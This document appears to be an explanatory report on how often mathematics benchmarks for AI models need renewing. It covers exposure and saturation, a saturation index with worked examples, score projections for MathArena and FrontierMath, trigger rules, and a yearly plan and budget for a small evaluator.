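Even a registry's scores stop being comparable with earlier ones if somebody changes its difficulty settings or corrects an answer program. Fixing the faulty family in the example above could raise a model's score by ten points with no change in the model. Cheng and colleagues store a version number with each draw, so that others can see which code produced a question.

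A benchmark's version should specify the prompt, computing budget, scoring method and date as well as the problems, according to Costa. For example, DeepSeek-v3.2's score on Project Euler doubled because MathArena raised its limit on running code. MathArena also refines how it writes ArXivMath questions between editions, so a difference between January and April scores could come from the question-writing method as well as the papers.

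After any such change, an evaluator can estimate its effect by running several models on both the old and new versions and comparing each model's two scores. This only works while the old models and code are still available.

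## How often each kind of benchmark needs renewing

An evaluator can decide when to renew a benchmark by estimating three intervals: the time until models may have trained on its problems (exposure), the time until the best models solve nearly all of them (saturation), and the time it takes to make a replacement. The benchmark stays useful until exposure or saturation, whichever comes first. If exposure takes eight months, saturation twelve and a replacement three, work on the replacement should start five months after the current edition comes out. If a replacement takes ten months, work has to start two months before the current edition comes out.

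| Problems | When exposure begins | How close to saturation | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME and HMMT | On the day of the contest | Already there, at 97% | Up to a year's wait, then a few days |
| ArXivMath | When the source paper appears | Close, at 91% on the June 2026 edition | A month |
| Questions that experts write for the test | When somebody publishes them or a provider records them | Weeks to over a year in recent cases | Weeks or months |
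| New draws from a registry | When the evaluator first uses them | The same as for earlier draws | Seconds |
| New families for a registry | When outsiders see the code or enough instances | Depends on the source problems | Days to build, longer to check |

New problems of the same difficulty restart the clock on exposure but not on saturation.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues calculate saturation from the best score on a leaderboard, s₁, the fifth-best, s₅, and the number of problems, n:

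SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the estimated random error in the difference between the two scores, and R is the size of the difference relative to that error. The index S is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the difference and close to 0 when it could not. Akhtar and colleagues call S high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 93% on a test of 30 problems:

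SE = √((0.0291 + 0.0651) / 5.48) = 0.131

R = 0.04 / 0.131 = 0.305

S = exp(−0.093) = 0.91

With 3,000 problems and the same scores, the index is 0.39, which counts as moderate.

The usual formula for a standard error divides by n, not √n. This damping treats 30 problems as if they were 5.5, and 3,000 as if they were 55. Akhtar and colleagues introduced it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen problems to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever look saturated. The choice makes a large difference to the result:

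| Problems counted as | Index with 30 problems | Index with 3,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever the size | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| √n | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| n | 0.60 | Practically 0 |

If the 3,000 problems are independent, a four-point gap is about seven standard errors, so the damped index greatly understates how well the test separates the models. The index is less misleading for a registry, whose instances are not independent.

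When Akhtar and colleagues removed the damping, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one has crossed a fixed threshold.

A larger test can separate the current models more precisely, but it doesn't make the problems harder. With 3,000 problems, the best model in the example still fails only 3% of them, so a better model can gain at most 3 percentage points. If the next generation's best and fifth-best scores are 99.5% and 99.0%, the index returns to 0.91.

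The formula also doesn't measure how close the scores are to 100%. ArXivLean's three highest published scores in May 2026 were 17.1%, 17.1% and 14.6%, on 41 problems. Akhtar and colleagues also tested a variant of the index that uses the third-best score instead of the fifth. This variant gives ArXivLean an index of 0.99, although the best models failed 83% of the problems. An evaluator who uses the index therefore also has to check the top score.

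### What 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and compared them by age, access and how people made them. Of the 60, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

| Property | Finding | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 43% of those up to two years old were saturated, and 55% of those over five years old | The trend is not statistically significant |
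| Public or private | No meaningful difference | Only four were private |
| Human or synthetic | Expert-curated ones were less saturated than others of similar age; fully synthetic ones also had low saturation | The synthetic ones are recent |
| Templates | No significant difference between 14 benchmarks with templates and 46 without | The study did not track whether anyone refreshed the problems |

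Age is a poor basis for a fixed renewal schedule. Replacing every benchmark after two years would be too late for the 43% that had already saturated and too early for many others, since nearly half of the oldest still showed differences between models. However, age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the team analysed all the properties together.

The other factor was size. Larger tests were less saturated, but the index includes the number of problems, so some of this relationship follows from the formula.

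The study also can't show whether renewal delays saturation. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates and rotating hidden subsets, but they treated each benchmark's properties as fixed and did not compare renewed benchmarks with unrenewed ones.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) used a simpler criterion, whether any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had scored at least 80%. By August 2025, models had done so on 27 of 52 benchmarks. Of the remaining 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. Deveci and Ataman expected models to pass 80% on many of these within one or two years. New benchmarks are often designed to be too hard for current models, so this pattern doesn't show how long any one of them will last.

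### How long recent mathematics benchmarks lasted

Results from 2025 and 2026 give more direct estimates for hard mathematics.

| Benchmark | Early top score | Later top score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO | Just under 5% on the 2025 contest | 98% on the 2026 contest | About a year |
| Apex | 0% in August 2025, by design | 80% in May 2026 | About nine months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 | 14 months |
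| First Proof | 6 or 7 of 10 in June 2026 | 9 of 10 in October 2026 | Four months |

The USAMO and First Proof use new problems each time, so their figures are not lifetimes of a fixed set of problems, and their scores depend partly on how hard each edition is. The low USAMO score also covers only models released before the 2025 contest, while GPT-5.5 came out a month after the 2026 contest, although GPT-5.4 had already scored 95%.

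FrontierMath Tier 4 also changed during its 14 months. According to Epoch AI, the June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If correct solutions to all 19 had been marked wrong, no model could have scored more than 62% on the first version. Faulty problems can therefore make it seem that models' scores have room to improve when they have little left. On the revised version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

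Experts had expected these problems to last much longer. QbitAI (量子位) reports that Epoch once warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of Tier 4 for decades. The mathematician Terence Tao had thought that even Tier 3 might take AI several years to solve. An evaluator shouldn't base a renewal date on how hard the problems look to people.

Models can sometimes solve new expert-written questions from the start. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions in six weeks, mostly during a three-day workshop. Five models each tried every question once and left 41 unsolved. Twenty runs with each of three models reduced that to 16, and three runs with each of two models that reason for longer reduced it to two. The paper appeared less than three weeks after the team finished collecting questions. These figures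 count a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, so a single model's average score would be lower than 98%.

### Projecting MathArena's average

The best average score on MathArena rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% in May 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. A simple projection assumes that progress follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly near 0%, fastest at 50% and slowly again near 100%. On such a curve, the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), increase by the same amount each year:

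1. At 45%, the log-odds are ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20.
2. At 84%, they are ln(0.84 / 0.16) = 1.66, a rise of 1.86 in a year.
3. At 95%, they are 2.94, which requires a further rise of 1.28.
4. At the same rate, this takes 1.28 / 1.86 = 0.69 years, or about eight months.

The average would therefore reach 95% in January 2027. Two points are too few to test whether the curve has the right shape, and some of the averaged results are estimates for models that MathArena did not run.

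A bigger problem is that the average combines benchmarks at very different stages. The next table applies the same yearly rise to each benchmark separately.

| Benchmark | Top score in May 2026 | Months from then to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 97% | Already passed |
| Apex | 80% | 10 |
| ArXivMath | 74% | 12 |
| BrokenArXiv | 72% | 13 |
| ArXivLean | 17% | 29 |

On this projection, when the overall average reaches 95%, the top ArXivLean score will be only about 43%. Replacing all the benchmarks then would be too late for AIME and much too early for ArXivLean.

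Scores also rise at different rates on different benchmarks. From 2025 to 2026, the log-odds of the top USAMO score rose by about 6.8, more than three times as fast as MathArena's average. At the USAMO rate, ArXivLean scores would reach 95% in eight months, instead of 29 at the average rate. Depending on the rate, ArXivLean would saturate between January 2027 and October 2028, so an evaluator needs to keep measuring scores on it.

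Scores on ArXivMath already seem to be ahead of the projection. LLM Reference lists Claude Opus 5 at 91.3% on the June 2026 edition, a score the projected curve does not reach until January 2027. But the June questions may have been easier than those from January to April.

### A schedule for each supply

Harvested benchmarks need a new edition for each generation of models. To get a clean score, an evaluator can wait for the first edition after a model's release. The wait is about a month for ArXivMath but can be a year for AIME. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-6 Astra in September, and that year's AIME was already too old to give any of them a fully clean score.

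To compare models, the evaluator also has to test them all on the same edition. If GPT-6 Astra is tested on the October edition of ArXivMath and its closest rival has been tested only on the June one, the evaluator needs to test the rival on the October edition too. Each major release therefore requires new runs for several models, though not for every older one.

When top scores on new editions approach 100%, more editions from the same source won't help distinguish the best models. The evaluator then needs to switch to a harder source, as MathArena did when it moved from short-answer contests to research papers.

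A registry calls for several kinds of renewal, each at its own pace:

- **New draws for every test run.** They cost almost nothing and prevent a model from gaining by remembering exact instances.
- **New families once outsiders know the old ones.** This can happen when the code leaks, when a developer says it has trained on the families, or when providers have recorded many of the questions.
- **Harder families when scores approach the ceiling.** VeRA's automatic changes made problems harder only when models had solved more than about 57% of the originals, so the evaluator may need harder source problems instead.

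To check whether a model has practised on the families in regular use, an evaluator can keep some families with different methods unused and compare scores on the two groups. New problems from the families in regular use would not reveal this practice, as the ArgGYM experiment showed.

### Calendar rules and trigger rules

Under a calendar rule, the evaluator renews a benchmark at fixed times, such as every month or every February. Staff can plan for it, users know when to expect new scores, and neither the evaluator nor a developer can choose a convenient time for the renewal. But the evaluator may replace a test that still works, or keep one for months after it has stopped working.

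A trigger rule calls for renewing a benchmark after a specified event, such as a leak or a score above 95%. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons to retire or repair a benchmark, including saturation, contamination, frequent errors in the answers, unbalanced data, and tasks that no longer matter. It recommends repairing a benchmark when the fault affects only part of it, for instance by removing leaked items or introducing random variables. A benchmark whose task has become irrelevant usually has to be retired.

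San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical thresholds, so evaluators have to choose their own. A simple rule can easily be triggered by chance. Suppose a rule retires a 30-problem test as soon as any model scores at least 95%, which requires 29 correct answers. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem will score that high 18% of the time. If five such models take the test and their errors are independent, at least one will reach 95% in 64% of cases. Requiring at least three of the five to reach 95% reduces the chance of retiring the test to 5%.

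A trigger also has to fire early enough to leave time for making a replacement. On the logistic curve, the log-odds at which work should start are

2.94 − (yearly rise in log-odds) × (years needed for a replacement),

where 2.94 stands for a score of 95%. If a replacement takes six months and scores rise as fast as MathArena's average, work can wait until the top score is 88%. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose about three times as fast, by 5.7 a year. At that speed, work has to start at 52%, when the benchmark still seems to have years left.

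It also matters who decides that a benchmark is out of date. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that AI companies have little reason to give up benchmarks that make their models look good, and that a benchmark's creators may want to protect their earlier work. They therefore propose letting outside bodies, such as government agencies and industry panels, make that decision. Companies do sometimes announce that a benchmark is saturated when doing so helps advertise a new model, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath Tier 4.

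For most evaluators, it is best to review a benchmark on a schedule and replace it when it crosses a threshold set in advance. Reviewing it every three months, and after each major model release, makes saturation harder to overlook, and the threshold makes it harder to keep a saturated test for convenience. Akhtar and colleagues likewise recommend that designers decide before release how they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. New contest editions and new draws of generated problems can still follow a schedule, because they address exposure, which happens whether or not scores have risen.

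### Turning each new contest into families

An evaluator can combine new competition problems with generated ones. When a contest takes place, the evaluator tests existing models on its problems, which those models can't have seen before. A system such as VeRA then generates variants of each problem, and the evaluator tests later models on new variants as well as the originals.

Cheng and colleagues recommend reporting both scores and a measure of consistency, such as how often a model that solves an original problem also solves its variants. They also recommend including control benchmarks, as they did in their study. If models already solve nearly all the originals, the evaluator should add harder versions that experts have checked.

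Testing older and newer models on the same contest also helps to separate familiarity from difficulty. In this invented example, the evaluator tests both groups on the originals and on new instances:

| Models | Original problems | New instances | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released before the contest | 80% | 77% | 3 |
| Released after the contest | 92% | 83% | 9 |

The older models can't have trained on the contest, so their drop suggests that the new instances are about three points harder. The other six points of the newer models' drop are an estimate of how much familiarity raised their scores. With real results, the evaluator should compare the drops in log-odds.

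This design works only while the older models remain available. It also doesn't keep the families secret, because the contest is public and a developer can turn the same problems into families and train a model on them. Such a model would do well on both the originals and the new instances, so the table would show little or no familiarity effect.

### A year's plan for a small evaluator

Suppose a university group wants to test one new model a month in 2027, including leading models and smaller open ones. It can use MathArena's public questions and spend several thousand dollars on running models. The plan below assumes one attempt per problem at $1.26 (MathArena's average for GPT-5.5) and $11 to turn a contest problem into a family. ArXivLean costs about $400 per pass.

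| When | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| January | Write 12 private families and set them aside | Staff time |
| February | Run 63 new AIME and HMMT problems on six models already released | $476 |
| February and March | Turn the 63 problems into families and check two instances of each | $693 and about 63 hours |
| After each of 12 model releases | Run two new instances from each contest family and 30 new ArXivMath questions | $2,359 |
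| Every three months | Review the triggers and run ArXivLean on the two best models | $3,200 |
| Once, if practice on the families seems likely | Run ten instances of each private family on the suspected model and an older one | $302 |

The total is about $7,000, plus staff time. The 63 hours allow half an hour to check each of 126 instances. For models released in January and February, the group needs families from an earlier contest. It should also delay the ArXivMath part of each test until there are questions from papers newer than the model.

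Nearly half of the money goes to ArXivLean because the contests can no longer separate the best models. The contest families are mainly for comparing smaller models and checking whether strong ones reliably solve familiar kinds of problems. If ArXivLean has saturated by the first review, the group can spend its share on a harder test.

The group could set these triggers at the start of the year:

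| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The top score on a test passes 80% | Start looking for a harder source |
| At least three models from different developers pass 95% | Stop using the test to rank the leaders |
| A model does unusually well on the contest families compared with the private ones | Replace the contest families |
| Experts find errors in more than 2% of checked instances | Repair the affected families and rerun the models |

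If a replacement takes six months, the 80% threshold suits scores whose log-odds rise by about 3.1 a year, a rate between those of MathArena's average and FrontierMath Tier 4. The group should change the threshold if scores rise faster or slower than this.

The test for practice is weak because it has only 12 private families. These may also be harder or easier than the contest families, so the group has to compare the suspected model's gap between the two sets with an older model's. If the difference between the two models varies by 25 percentage points from family to family, only a shift of about 15 points would be clearly more than chance. The test would probably detect gains as large as those that practice produced on BeyondBench (21 points) and ArgGYM (33 points), but it would miss smaller ones. The group also needs to write new private families once it has sent the existing ones to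 a provider.

### Why faster renewal does not cure saturation

One objection is that new problems are no use if models can solve them immediately, and the results from 2026 largely support it. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on that year's new AIME, and the top score on ArXivMath passed 90% although its questions change every month. First Proof writes new research problems for each batch, but OpenAI's model still solved two more in October than in June. According to First, Proof, the best system also solved two more. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, had reported a score of six or seven out of ten on the earlier batch. Renewing the problems every month instead of every four months would not have made them harder.

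New problems still help to explain a high score. If a model scores 97% both on last year's contest and on problems published after its release, it can probably solve problems of that kind. The evaluator can then stop using the test to rank leading models, without worrying that contamination has hidden a weakness.

To separate the leading models again, the evaluator has to change what the test requires. Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one of four features of traditional reasoning benchmarks: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, and problems that human experts can solve better than AI. Some alternatives need few resources. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models in which step of the instructions each part first appears. Top models scored around 40% in May 2026, while people seemed to need less than half an hour to complete the task.

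Open mathematical problems are a much more expensive option. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems from 652 on a website that Bloom runs. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem, so a full test can cost up to $20,400. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other systems solved none.

A test this hard gives little evidence about which of the five systems is best, because a difference of two problems out of 68 could easily be chance. An evaluator gets mostly zeros by switching to a new test too early and mostly perfect scores by switching too late. Running the old and new tests side by side for a few months reduces this risk and supplies the shared results needed to link their scores.
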